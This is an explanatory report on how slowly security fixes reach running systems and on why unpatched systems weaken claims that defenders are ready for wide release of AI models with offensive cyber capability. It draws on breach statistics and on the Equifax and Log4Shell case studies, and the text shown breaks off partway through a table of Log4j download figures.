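# Slow Patching and Unpatchable Systems as Limits on Cyber Readiness for AI Release

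## How a fix reaches a running system, and how the delay is measured

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. An exploit is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a flaw. The usual remedy is a patch, or fix, which changes the software to remove the flaw. After a vendor writes a patch, the people who run the software have to install it, and attackers take advantage of the delay. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents, exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way for attackers to get in. It accounted for 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen or abused passwords.

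This delay now matters for AI policy because AI models have become good at finding and exploiting flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to a consortium of chosen organisations because it thought a broad release unwise (Sistany, 2026, *After Cheap Discovery*). Such limits give defenders time. Someone will eventually want to make a readiness claim, which is the argument that defenders have used that time well and that a model with strong offensive cyber capability can now be released to everyone. The claim matters most for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall it after release.

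When a vendor fixes a flaw in its product, everyone running a copy without the fix is still exposed. Counting them requires data on the installed base, which is all copies of the product actually running, whatever their version. The patched share is the fraction of affected systems that have a given fix at a given time.

### From discovery to restart

In an invented example, a small open-source library for reading image files contains a flaw. A medical software company has copied the library into a program for viewing scans, and a hospital runs that program on forty workstations.

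The first step in fixing a flaw depends on who finds it. If attackers find it first and start using it before a fix exists, it is a zero-day. A well-meaning finder reports it to the library's maintainers, and the flaw gets a public identifier called a CVE number. The finder and maintainers may agree on an embargo, keeping the flaw quiet while the maintainers work on a fix.

The maintainers then write the upstream fix, which corrects the original code but still has to be adopted by the products built on it. This part is often quick. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, searched the change histories of open-source projects for CVE numbers and analysed about 22,700 flaws in 9,800 projects. The median fix took a single recorded change to the code and arrived 34 days after the flaw became public. After 150 days, there was still a 20% chance that a project had not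 dealt with a flaw. They kept only fixes that arrived within a year, so the delays are probably somewhat longer than these figures suggest.

Once a flaw or its fix is public, the flaw is called an N-day, and systems without the fix remain vulnerable. The patch gap for a given system lasts from when outsiders can see the fix until that system has installed it. With open-source code, the gap can start before any announcement, because the corrected lines are public and a careful reader can work out from them what was wrong.

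The hospital can do little with the upstream fix, because its copy of the library is built into a medical software company's program. The company has to incorporate the fix, check what else the change might break, adapt it for older versions that customers still use, and fit it into a release schedule. Sistany argues that tasks like these cost more than writing the patch, so cheaper patch-writing by AI will not remove the bottleneck. He does not measure these costs, and he knows of no published breakdown that would settle the question.

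The company also decides which versions get an update. Every product eventually reaches its end of support, the date after which its manufacturer no longer issues security fixes. After that date, even a diligent hospital has no new fixes to install.

If an update comes out, the hospital controls when it is installed. Its technicians first test the update, since a patch that breaks the scan viewer can also do harm, and then wait until they can take machines out of use. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, point out that some systems cannot go offline regularly, and that many organisations are reluctant to change anything without assurance that the update is stable. The technicians then install the update and restart the affected software. A running program generally keeps its old code in memory until it is restarted, so a workstation can have the corrected version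 on its disk and still be vulnerable. On phones and in web browsers, an automatic updater does nearly all of this, and the owner only has to restart the device or browser.

A hospital that cannot install the fix can still use a compensating control, which is a measure that makes an unpatched flaw harder to reach or use. For example, it might isolate the workstations from the internet. The flaw remains, and Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) warns that a later change to the surrounding controls can expose it again.

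So even if the library's maintainers do everything right, they have no control over any later step, and they usually do not know that the hospital exists.

### Measuring the delay

Nobody keeps a register of the installed base, so researchers estimate it from whatever records they can get. Each kind of record misses different things.

One method is to scan the internet. A company sends requests to public addresses and infers from the replies which software version is running there. This needs no cooperation from the owner, so it covers organisations that would never share their data. It cannot reach anything behind a firewall, so it would miss the hospital's forty workstations. When a flaw disappears, an outsider cannot always tell whether the owner patched the machine, unplugged it or moved it out of the scan's reach.

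Many organisations also run scanners inside their own networks, and the firms that sell these scanners pool the anonymised results. These records are far more detailed, but they cover only organisations that look for flaws, which presumably patch better than those that do not.

The third source is update logs, in which a vendor or a security program on the computer records when each machine receives a new version. These logs work well for browsers and desktop programs but rarely exist for equipment that doesn't send reports back.

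Most of the recent figures cover flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains the catalogue, which is also a basis for US federal patching deadlines. By Qualys' count, it held 1,517 of the 315,354 flaws published by February 2026, or 0.48%. Organisations have the most reason to fix these flaws, so the figures probably make patching look better than it is overall.

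The most commonly quoted number is the median time to patch, which is easy to misread because it leaves out servers that were never patched. If an organisation has 100 affected servers and patches only 40, half of them within nine days, its median time to patch is nine days, even though the other 60 servers are still vulnerable.

Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, avoids this. It starts from all affected systems and tracks the share still open. Przymus and colleagues use the standard version, the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

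S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all times tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of systems fixed at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still open just before. If 20 of 100 servers get the patch on day 5 and 10 more on day 20, the share still open after day 20 is (1 − 20/100) × (1 − 10/80) = 0.70. A server that leaves the study unpatched counts as open until it was last observed. The result is a curve of exposure over time that includes systems that never get fixed.

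### A simple model of the exposed share

Lohn and Jackson, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used about the simplest such curve there is. They assumed that every unpatched system has the same chance of getting the patch on any given day. The exposed share then shrinks exponentially, and after t days it is

e^(−t/144)

With a value of 144, half of all systems are patched after about 100 days (144 × ln 2 = 99.8). Lohn and Jackson took the 100 days from a 2015 study by Antonio Nappa and colleagues. As Przymus and colleagues describe it, that study followed ten popular desktop programs on 8.4 million computers over five years, so the evidence is old and covers only one kind of software. Lohn and Jackson say the exact value matters less to them than how the parts of the model relate.

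They then compared this curve with the time it takes to write patches and exploits. About 78% of patches already exist when the flaw becomes public. For the remaining flaws, the share of systems that were unpatched while an exploit existed rose to 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year. Installing those patches five times faster made a large difference but writing them instantly made little, which is a reason to doubt that AI-written patches will solve the problem.

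Their exploit timings come from the years before capable AI, and attackers have since sped up. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from the security company Rapid7. If an exploit is ready on the first day, the exposed share equals the unpatched share, and the model reduces to e^(−t/144).

That formula has an obvious defect. It runs down to zero, so with enough patience every system gets fixed. Lohn and Jackson themselves remark that some systems "may never be able to implement the patch", but their equation has no place for them. It is easy to add one. Let u be the never-patched share, the fraction of affected systems that will not receive the fix before their owners retire them. The exposed share becomes

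u + (1 − u)e^(−t/144)

The table shows the formula's results for u = 10%. This value is an assumption chosen to illustrate how the formula behaves, so the results are not estimates for any real product. In the last column, u is still 10%, but all other systems patch five times faster.

| Days since the fix | Exposed, u = 0 | Exposed, u = 10% | Exposed, u = 10%, patching five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
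| 30 | 81% | 83% | 42% |
| 90 | 54% | 58% | 14% |
| 180 | 29% | 36% | 10% |
| 365 | 8% | 17% | 10% |

In the first month, systems that will never be patched are a small share of those still unpatched, because almost no one has applied the fix yet. After a year, they are more than half. Faster patching helps a great deal in the early months, but it doesn't help the tenth of systems that will never be patched.

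The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what temporarily restricting an AI model can achieve. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months. Suppose that a restricted model finds a flaw and, optimistically, that the vendor releases a fix the same day. With u at 10%, 49% of affected systems would still be exposed if an equally skilled open-weight model appeared four months later, and 31% if it appeared seven months later.

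### Current figures, and why they disagree

Verizon found that organisations fully remediated only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. The figures cover 13,000 organisations and a period ending in October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so they predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws.

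The 26% counts only the KEV flaws that organisations fixed fully. Sistany, drawing on the same Verizon report, adds that the share left entirely untouched rose from 12% to 16%. That leaves about 58% that organisations had fixed on some machines but not others. The 26% therefore does not mean that three quarters of systems are unpatched.

Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records and published its own analysis of them. It counts each flaw on each machine as one instance. From the year ending October 2024 to the year ending October 2025, the number of KEV instances grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, while the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days. The share still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%. Writing for Qualys, Abbasi (2026) concludes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that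 defenders worked as hard as ever but the workload grew beyond what they could handle. Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, took the same view in remarks quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*: "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible."

The load on patching teams may well have grown. Organisations closed more instances than in any earlier year, and Qualys found that the number of organisations in the data had grown only modestly, so most of the growth was in flaws per organisation. But the steady nine-day median is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only closed instances. It would also have stayed flat if teams had dealt with the easy machines and left more of the difficult ones alone. The average time to closure fell from 32.0 days to 23.6, which could reflect real improvement or could mean that more of the slow cases had not closed at all. Qualys recommends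 automated patching, which it also sells.

Moody's, the credit-rating agency, has the longest figure. Its report of 19 October 2026 puts the median remediation time at 87 days for KEV flaws and 107 days for flaws outside the catalogue. DIGIT's *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds* (2026) traces the 87-day figure to Moody's research of March 2026 on more than 9,000 organisations that the agency rates. The data come from Bitsight's internet scans, date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Moody's cautioned that remediation times may have changed since, as Poireault notes.

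Nine, 43 and 87 days look like a flat contradiction. They measure different things.

| Source | What has to happen for the clock to stop | What the data cover | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | One machine no longer has the flaw | Scanner records, closed instances only | 9 days from detection |
| Verizon | The organisation has fully resolved the flaw | Records from 13,000 organisations | 43 days from detection |
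| DIGIT, on Moody's | The flaw is no longer visible from the internet | Internet scans of more than 9,000 rated organisations | 87 days |

Much of the gap between nine and 43 days could come from the difference in what is counted alone. An organisation has fully resolved a flaw only when it has patched its last affected machine, which takes far longer than the typical one. If an organisation has 20 affected machines, each with an independent, exponentially distributed delay whose median is nine days, the median time until all 20 have the patch is about 44 days. Delays in practice are not independent, and the close match with Verizon's number is luck, but the effect is real and large.

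Moody's number differs for other reasons. Internet scans miss internal machines, which in many organisations include the well-managed office computers that update overnight. The starting point is probably earlier as well. Poireault describes the 87 days as running from disclosure of the flaw, whereas Verizon and Qualys count from when a scanner first detects it on the organisation's own systems. The organisations are also large. In a related Moody's study, reported by Sivesind (2026) in *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*, 78% of organisations in the top tenth by number of internet-facing assets had old, unpatched KEV flaws, against 7.2% in the bottom tenth.

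The three medians are of little use for a readiness claim, because a median describes the system in the middle of the queue, and attackers with a capable model can look for the ones at the end. The evidence on those slowest systems is thinner but fairly consistent. In that same study of about 9,500 issuers, Moody's Ratings (2026) found that in any given month close to 40% had an unpatched KEV flaw more than 45 days old. Sivesind adds that more than a quarter had one open for over a year. Tenable, another scanner company that supplied Verizon with data, sorted KEV flaws by product type in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) and found that more than 50% of assets were unremediated in nearly every category.

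Qualys' survival curve is the best public view of the tail. In the year to October 2025, 68.1% of KEV instances were still open seven days after CISA listed the flaw, 35.0% after 28 days, 20.6% after 91, 13.4% after 182 and 9.0% after 364. A constant daily chance of patching does not fit these numbers. The open share fell at a rate that would halve it in about 22 days between day 7 and day 28, but in more than 300 days between day 182 and day 364. Lohn and Jackson's formula gives 82% exposed at day 28, far above Qualys' 35.0%, but 8% after a year, close to Qualys' 9.0%. The comparison is rough because the two measures count from different events. Organisations that scan their networks seem to patch most machines much faster than the old desktop data would suggest, but to end the year with about the same share unpatched.

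A year of data cannot show how much of that 9% will never get the fix. Some of those machines will get the patch in the second year. On the other hand, Qualys left out records classed as ignored or disabled, which may include flaws that owners had decided to live with, and flaws listed late in the year were observed for less time, which makes the tail look slightly better than it is. The open share had nearly stopped falling, going from 9.7% on day 280 to 9.0% on day 364, with about 47 million instances remaining. The organisations' own scanners had already found all of them. Qualys attributes the slowdown to systems too critical to interrupt, machines with no clear owner, old architecture, narrow maintenance windows and updates that have to be installed by hand.

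## Equifax, 2017: a fix available and not installed

Equifax is one of the three large US credit reporting agencies, which collect records of people's borrowing and repayment and sell them to lenders. In 2017 attackers entered its network through a flaw that already had a fix, and took personal data on more than 145 million people. The server they used had no clear owner and was reachable from the internet. Three official inquiries established how the breach happened.

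*Data Protection* (2018) is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress. GAO staff interviewed Equifax officials, visited a data centre and read the forensic analysis by the company's security consultant, but they did not independently verify Equifax's account. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee spent 14 months on the case, reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees from the IT side, according to the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). Equifax complained that the staff's report contained significant inaccuracies, as SiliconANGLE's *Congress finds Equifax failed to take basic security measures* (2018) noted. In March 2019, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered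 a Devastating Data Breach*, which drew on Equifax's internal audits and compared the company with its two main competitors. The inquiries differ on some details but agree on the order of events.

| Date in 2017 | Days since the fix | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | 0 | The Apache Software Foundation announces the flaw and releases a fix |
| 8 March | 1 | The US government's computer emergency team sends out an alert |
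| 9 March | 2 | Equifax's security team orders staff to patch within 48 hours |
| 10 March | 3 | Outsiders find a vulnerable Equifax server and run commands on it |
| 15 March | 8 | Equifax scans its network and does not find that server |
| 13 May | 67 | Attackers begin to take data |
| 29 July | 144 | Equifax notices the intrusion |
| 30 July | 145 | Equifax takes the server offline |
| 7 September | 184 | Equifax tells the public |

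The flaw was in Apache Struts, free software that companies use to build web applications. Anyone on the internet could run commands on a server that used a vulnerable version by sending it a specially written web request. One such server at Equifax hosted the online dispute portal, where consumers upload documents to challenge errors in their credit reports.

### Why the patch never reached the portal

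Equifax's security team reacted quickly, emailing more than 400 people within two days of the announcement, and the 48-hour deadline was strict. But the recipient list was out of date, and GAO found that the email did not reach the people who would have had to install the patch. The Senate subcommittee identified one of them, a developer who knew that Equifax used Struts but was not on the list. His supervisor received the email but did not pass it on.

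The security team relied on a mass email because Equifax had no complete inventory, meaning a list of every system it ran, the software inside each one and the person responsible for it. With such a list, someone could have looked up Struts, found the dispute portal and phoned its owner. Instead, the team had to hope that the right person would recognise their own system from the description in the email. The Senate subcommittee found that Equifax's own auditors had pointed out the missing inventory in 2015. The same audit counted more than 8,500 known flaws that had been open for over 90 days, and described patching at Equifax as running on an honour system.

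The portal's age made things worse. House staff traced the dispute system back to the 1970s. Equifax had built it for itself, so no supplier was going to send an update. Equifax's own developers had to notice that the portal contained Struts (a problem that was far more widespread with Log4Shell), install the corrected version and test it. This combined the work of the software company and the hospital in the earlier example.

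The scan of 15 March was supposed to catch whatever the email had missed. It found nothing, which seemed reassuring, but congressional investigators found that it had checked a top-level directory, while the portal's copy of Struts was in a subdirectory. Here too an inventory would have helped, because the security team would have known how many copies of Struts to expect and would have had reason to doubt a scan that found none.

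The failed scan also points to a gap in scanner companies' remediation figures, which cover only flaws that a scanner has detected. Equifax's scanner never detected this one, so the portal would not have appeared in such data. The 9% of instances still open after a year in Qualys' data therefore excludes undetected flaws like this one, and nobody knows how many there are.

Finally, nobody checked that the portal's owners had carried out the order to patch, so the server could remain vulnerable after the security team issued it. After the breach, Equifax told GAO that it was introducing a new process to find flaws, patch them and confirm that the patches had worked.

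The 48-hour patching deadline might not have kept out the first intruders even if staff had met it. It ran out on 11 March, and outsiders had already run commands on the portal on 10 March, using attack software they had got from somewhere else. They took no data, however, and GAO treats the theft that began in May as a separate incident. A patch does not remove a back door that an intruder has already installed, but GAO mentions no back door from March. On that account, Equifax was lucky to have nine weeks between the deadline and the first theft, and a patch installed on time would have closed the hole before anyone used it to steal data.

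Nor was 67 days an extraordinary delay. In Qualys' recent data, about a fifth of instances were still open after 91 days.

### Why nobody saw the theft

The attackers sent their commands and took out the data over encrypted connections, as ordinary visitors to a website do. Equifax had a device meant to decrypt such traffic, inspect it for signs of attack and send it on. To do that, the device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential with an expiry date. The certificate had expired and nobody had replaced it.

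An inspection device with an expired certificate could have blocked the traffic it was unable to read. Equifax's device let that traffic through uninspected, so the portal kept working for customers and no outage prompted anyone to investigate. Blocking would have taken a public website down when the certificate expired, but the outage would have led someone to renew the certificate that afternoon.

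The inquiries disagree about when the certificate expired. GAO puts the expiry about ten months before the breach. The House report, as quoted by Tech Monitor, describes the device as inactive for 19 months, and the Senate subcommittee dates the lapse to November 2016. By all three accounts, the device was inactive throughout the theft. House staff counted more than 300 expired certificates, according to Engadget's *House committee says Equifax data breach was 'entirely preventable'* (2018). Tracking certificates is another inventory problem, and Equifax had failed at it in much the same way.

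On 29 July an administrator doing routine checks finally replaced the certificate. Inspection resumed, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, including system commands that were not part of normal operations. Equifax blocked several internet addresses, and when the suspicious activity continued the next day, it took the portal offline. The attackers had been taking data for about 76 days, and Equifax discovered them by renewing the certificate rather than by noticing that the patch was missing.

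### From one server to 51 databases

The dispute portal needed only three databases, and the breach would have been much smaller if the attackers had reached only those. But Equifax had not separated its databases from one another, a measure called segmentation, so the attackers could search other systems from the portal. They found usernames and passwords that Equifax had stored unencrypted, and used them to enter another 48 databases unrelated to the portal.

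The attackers then ran about 9,000 queries, far more than normal operations required. Equifax had set no limit on how often a system could query the databases, so the volume alone triggered no alert. According to Tech Monitor's account of the House report, 265 of the queries found unencrypted personal data. The attackers took the results out in small pieces to blend in with ordinary web traffic.

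Segmentation is a compensating control that would have left the attackers with much less to gain from the Struts flaw. Equifax officials gave GAO four main causes. Only one, the failure to identify the vulnerable server, was about patching. The others were failure to detect the attack, lack of segmentation, and poor control over access to sensitive data.

Good internal barriers let an organisation survive a missed patch. But the same management weaknesses that leave a server unpatched tend to leave passwords unprotected and certificates expired. At Equifax the internal barriers were in no better shape than the patching, and it would be a mistake to multiply the failure rates of the two as if they were independent.

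### The victims and the bill

Equifax first put the number of affected Americans at 143 million. It reached this figure by rerunning the attackers' queries on a separate system and matching the incomplete records they returned against its own files. In late September 2017 it found that one query, which it had thought returned nothing, had exposed another 2.5 million people, and on 2 October it raised the total to 145.5 million. In March 2018 it added about 2.4 million whose names and partial driver's licence details were in a table it had overlooked. Some of these people were already in the earlier total, and by August 2018 Equifax had not worked out how many. SiliconANGLE gives a later company figure of 146.6 million. The breach exposed the Social Security numbers of almost all the affected Americans. US lenders and agencies use these numbers to identify people, and they are hard to change.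 The breach also affected nearly a million people outside the United States.

Penalties came slowly. CBS News reported that a year after the public learned of the breach, regulators in eight states had obtained a consent order requiring Equifax to improve its security, without an admission of wrongdoing, but no federal agency had announced any enforcement action. The US tax authority ended one of its contracts with the company, and Britain's data protection regulator fined it £500,000. In July 2019, Equifax settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and most US states for at least $575 million and possibly as much as $700 million, which is at most five dollars for each person affected.

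### Was it one careless employee?

Richard Smith, who had stepped down as chief executive a week earlier, gave the best-known explanation at an October 2017 hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Oversight of the Equifax Data Breach* (2017). He blamed a person who did not pass on the order to patch and a scanner that did not find the flaw. The day before the hearing, Equifax had dismissed Graeme Payne, a senior vice president in its IT organisation, for not forwarding the security team's email. Engadget described the person at fault as "one lone technician".

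This explanation is partly right. If Payne had forwarded the alert, the right developer might well have patched the portal in March. But House staff found that nobody had told Payne to forward it, and that Equifax had no clear lines of authority in its IT structure. GAO reports that before the breach, the chief security officer, whose staff ordered patches, reported to the chief legal officer, while the chief information officer, whose staff installed them, reported to the chief executive.

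The explanation also relies on employees being unrealistically reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 50 vulnerable systems and each system's owner has a 98% chance of acting on the email. The chance that all 50 systems get the patch is only 0.98^50, or 36%. A check that catches nine out of ten omissions would cut each system's chance of being missed from 2% to 0.2%, and raise the chance that all 50 get the patch to about 90%. Firing the one owner who forgot would barely improve these odds. Equifax had intended the scan to be its check, but the scan did not work.

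House staff called the breach "entirely preventable". Such verdicts call for a little caution because missed steps look obvious after a disaster, but the 2015 audit removes most of that concern here. Equifax's own auditors had described the missing inventory and the honour system two years before the breach, when no one had reason to look for a scapegoat, and the company had not fixed them.

### One company out of three

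Congress investigated Equifax because it had suffered a catastrophic breach. A case chosen for that reason can show how a large, wealthy company can fail to install a patch, but not how often this happens. The only evidence of frequency is the kind of survey data that Verizon, Qualys and Moody's publish, which has gaps.

The Senate subcommittee compared Equifax with its two main competitors, which faced the same flaw in the same month. TransUnion began patching its vulnerable versions of Struts within days. Experian hired a security firm that found a vulnerable server, and Experian then took the server offline and began patching. Three companies are a small sample, and the two competitors, which had no breach, did not undergo 14 months of investigation as Equifax did. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that patching was impossible for a company of this type.

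An outsider could have learned little from Equifax's own assurances. In mid-March 2017, its security team could have reported in good faith that it had received the government alert, ordered every relevant employee to patch within 48 hours, and scanned the network without finding a vulnerable copy of Struts on the portal. By then, intruders had been running commands on the portal for most of a week.

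## Log4Shell, 2021 to 2026: a flaw buried inside other software

Equifax had built its dispute portal itself, so its own developers could have replaced the flawed copy of Struts. Many organisations exposed to Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021, were in a worse position because the flawed code was inside products they had bought, and the makers of those products had often received it inside other software. The first fix came out one day after the flaw became public, but five years later developers still download vulnerable versions of Log4j millions of times a month.

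### What the flaw allowed

Log4j is a free library that programs written in Java use to keep logs, which are running records of what a program does, such as who signed in and which requests failed. Nearly every program needs logs and few programmers want to write the logging code themselves, so Log4j ended up in thousands of other software packages. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that also released the Struts fix.

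In July 2013 Log4j's volunteers accepted a new feature from an outside contributor. It let Log4j look up information elsewhere, including on other computers, when a log message contained a certain kind of reference. Log4j followed these references even in text from strangers, and programs log a lot of such text, such as what people type into a login form. An attacker who got the right text into a log could make the server fetch and run the attacker's code.

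An attacker could exploit the flaw without a password or a mistake by an employee. US government analysts gave it a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). It was the first review by the Board, which the US government had created to study major cyber incidents. The Board heard from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, and concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j had no resources for one.

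| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reports the flaw to Apache |
| 29 November | Apache's developers start discussing a fix in public view |
| 1 December | Earliest known use of the flaw, probably a test of the engineer's demonstration |
| 5 December | Apache adds the corrected code to its public source |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw on WeChat |
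| 10 December | Apache releases version 2.15.0, the first fix |
| 14 December | A second flaw that lets attackers run code becomes public, fixed in 2.16.0 |
| 18 December | A third flaw, which can make a program stop working, becomes public, fixed in 2.17.0 |
| 28 December | A fourth flaw becomes public, fixed in 2.17.1 |

The patch gap opened before the official release, because outsiders could read the proposed fix up to 11 days before they could install it. The Board thought it reasonable to suspect that the Chinese security company, or someone connected to it, had worked out the flaw from a test version Apache published on 6 December, but it could not confirm this. Apache had considered an embargo but judged it impractical for such widely used software.

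Mass exploitation began almost at once. One technology company saw a spike in scanning less than two hours after the flaw became public. By 14 December Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempts per second. Some of this activity came from researchers looking for vulnerable servers to warn people, and many organisations could not tell them from attackers. The fixes also kept changing, so a team that had worked through its first weekend to install version 2.15.0 had reason to patch again up to three times before the new year.

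### How one fix waits for another

A dependency is a piece of software that another piece of software needs. A program's developers choose its direct dependencies, but those have dependencies of their own, which may have more in turn. The developers receive the whole chain, whether or not they look at it.

Suppose a search library contains Log4j, a document-management toolkit contains the search library, and a hospital's records program contains the toolkit. The hospital has never heard of Log4j, and the records company may not have either. Each supplier waits for a new release from the one below it, then tests that release and publishes its own. The delays in this table are invented.

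| Who has to act | What they wait for | Days they need | Days since the Log4j fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search library | Log4j's fix | 10 | 10 |
| Document toolkit | New search library | 30 | 40 |
| Records program | New toolkit | 60 | 100 |
| Hospital | New records program | 30 | 130 |

None of these suppliers is especially slow, yet the hospital stays exposed for more than four months. Even if its technicians installed the update on the day it came out, the hospital would be exposed for 100 days. A scanner on the hospital's network that found the flaw on the first day would record all 130 days as the hospital's remediation time.

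The fix also stops if any one supplier never passes it on. If each supplier independently had an 80% chance of passing on the fix within 150 days of receiving it, roughly the rate Przymus and colleagues found for open-source projects, all three would do so only 51% of the time (0.8³). With five suppliers, the figure would be 33%.

The records company can cut the hospital's wait from 130 days to 90 by specifying the fixed version of Log4j directly, without waiting for the toolkit or the search library. When Java's build tools find two versions of a library in the chain, they generally use the one named closest to the top. This works only if the company knows that its software includes Log4j and the old search library still runs properly with the new version.

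The hospital also had options. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that when no update was available, organisations took measures such as filtering suspicious traffic, disconnecting machines and deleting the flawed part of Log4j from the installed program, though deleting the code also required knowing where it was.

### How deep Log4j was buried

Google (2021) counted the affected packages in Maven Central, the main public store from which Java developers download libraries. Its first count, on 16 December 2021, was 35,863 packages, or more than 8% of the store, but this included a companion component that turned out not to have the flaw. The corrected count, as of 19 December, was over 17,000 packages, or about 4%. This was still exceptional, since the median security advisory for Maven Central affects less than 0.1% of packages.

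Google's figures on depth are approximate because they come from the first, larger count. Only about 7,000 of the 35,863 packages listed Log4j as a direct dependency. The flaw was more than one level down in over 80% of the packages, five levels down in most, and nine levels down in some. By comparison, the chain of three suppliers in the hospital example is fairly short.

Fixes take longer to spread in Java because developers usually specify an exact version of each library they use, so someone has to change the version number and publish a new release. In npm, the equivalent store for JavaScript, developers commonly accept any version within a range. The next build then picks up the fix automatically, though Google points out that it can pick up new problems the same way.

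By 19 December, a quarter of the affected packages had a fixed version, which is impressive for ten days of mostly unpaid work. But when Google looked at all published critical advisories for earlier flaws in Maven Central, it found that only 48% of the affected packages had ever received a fix. It expected the Log4Shell clean-up to take years.

Log4j was an extreme case of a common pattern, in which software is exposed to flaws in the packages it depends on. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) examined about 4.1 million releases in an August 2024 snapshot. About 1% contained a known flaw in their own code. Another 46.8% had no known flaw of their own but depended, directly or indirectly, on something that did. Across all of Maven Central, a package with a flaw had an average of 17,993 releases depending on it directly and 142,948 at the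 next level, about eight times as many.

The 46.8% figure overstates the danger, because a program can include a flawed library without using the flawed part, and many of the releases are old ones that few people still run. The study's average patch time of around 1,700 days can also mislead, because it is measured from when a flaw first enters the code. Log4Shell took more than eight years to fix by that measure, although Apache released version 2.15.0 16 days after the engineer's report.

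Customers again had to wait for suppliers to fix their products in November 2026, this time because of a Java flaw nicknamed Java4Shell. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that attackers were already trying to exploit it while Cisco, Red Hat and other suppliers were still working on fixes, though nobody had confirmed a successful attack. More such waits are likely, since an AI-powered clearinghouse run by IBM had found hundreds of Java flaws by October, according to *IBM’s AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse finds hundreds of Java flaws* (Geller, 2026).

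### A smaller disaster than experts predicted

In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and forecast that vulnerable copies would remain in systems for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". The Board was also surprised that it had learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and that exploitation in general had been lower than many experts had predicted.

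Log4Shell is evidence against using the share of unpatched systems to forecast damage. The flaw had the highest possible severity score, attackers were using it within hours, and many organisations had still not finished patching seven months later, yet no catastrophe followed.

Exploitation of Log4j may have been undercounted. The Board found no authoritative source on it. Many organisations did not record whether an intruder had used Log4j, and those that did were rarely required to report it. The Board's 90-day review also did not reach some sectors, including medical devices and home networking equipment. One security company investigated several ransomware cases involving the flaw from the first three months of 2022, and others saw state-backed groups and cryptocurrency miners using it. But undercounting is a poor explanation for the absence of a catastrophe, because a long power cut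 or a closed hospital network would have been hard to hide. The US intelligence community also told the Board that its own analysis did not contradict the findings.

The mild outcome of 2022 is also partly due to defenders working extremely hard. One person told the Board that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend". A federal cabinet department spent 33,000 staff hours protecting its own networks, or about 16 people working full time for a year. Across the organisations the Board heard from, such efforts delayed other important work, including fixes for other flaws. Defenders can perhaps do this once every few years but could not do it every month, so the 2022 outcome is weak evidence about a period in which AI finds serious flaws much more often.

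Attackers had limited time too. Someone who gets into a server still has to work out what it is connected to and whether anything there is worth stealing, and in 2022 skilled people did most of that by hand. The Board did not test this explanation, but it matters for AI policy. If a shortage of skilled labour limited the damage, a widely available model that can do the same work would remove that protection while the systems stayed unpatched. More of the protection would survive if good network defences were the reason. Anyone citing Log4Shell as reassurance about readiness would have to establish how much each contributed, and the public evidence does not settle that.

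Attackers still target old copies of Log4j. In October 2026 an attacker used a five-year-old flaw to get into servers holding 6.8 million documents, and the Russian site SecurityLab filed the case under Log4Shell. According to *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026), the attacker knew the database's structure and checked its contents, but there was no sign yet of mass copying.

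### Five years of downloads

The longest public series on Log4Shell's persistence comes from Sonatype, the company that maintains Maven Central. It tracks the share of Log4j downloads that contain the flaw. Woollacott (2026), in *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable*, gives the earliest and latest shares, and Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) gives the 2025 share. The figures for the remaining years are second-hand, from IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, DFRLab's *Driving Software Recalls* (2023) and BestHub's *Sonatype 2023 Supply Chain Report*.

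| Period | Vulnerable share of Log4j downloads | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At disclosure, December 2021 | More than 99% | Woollacott |
| January 2022 | Nearly half | IT Pro |
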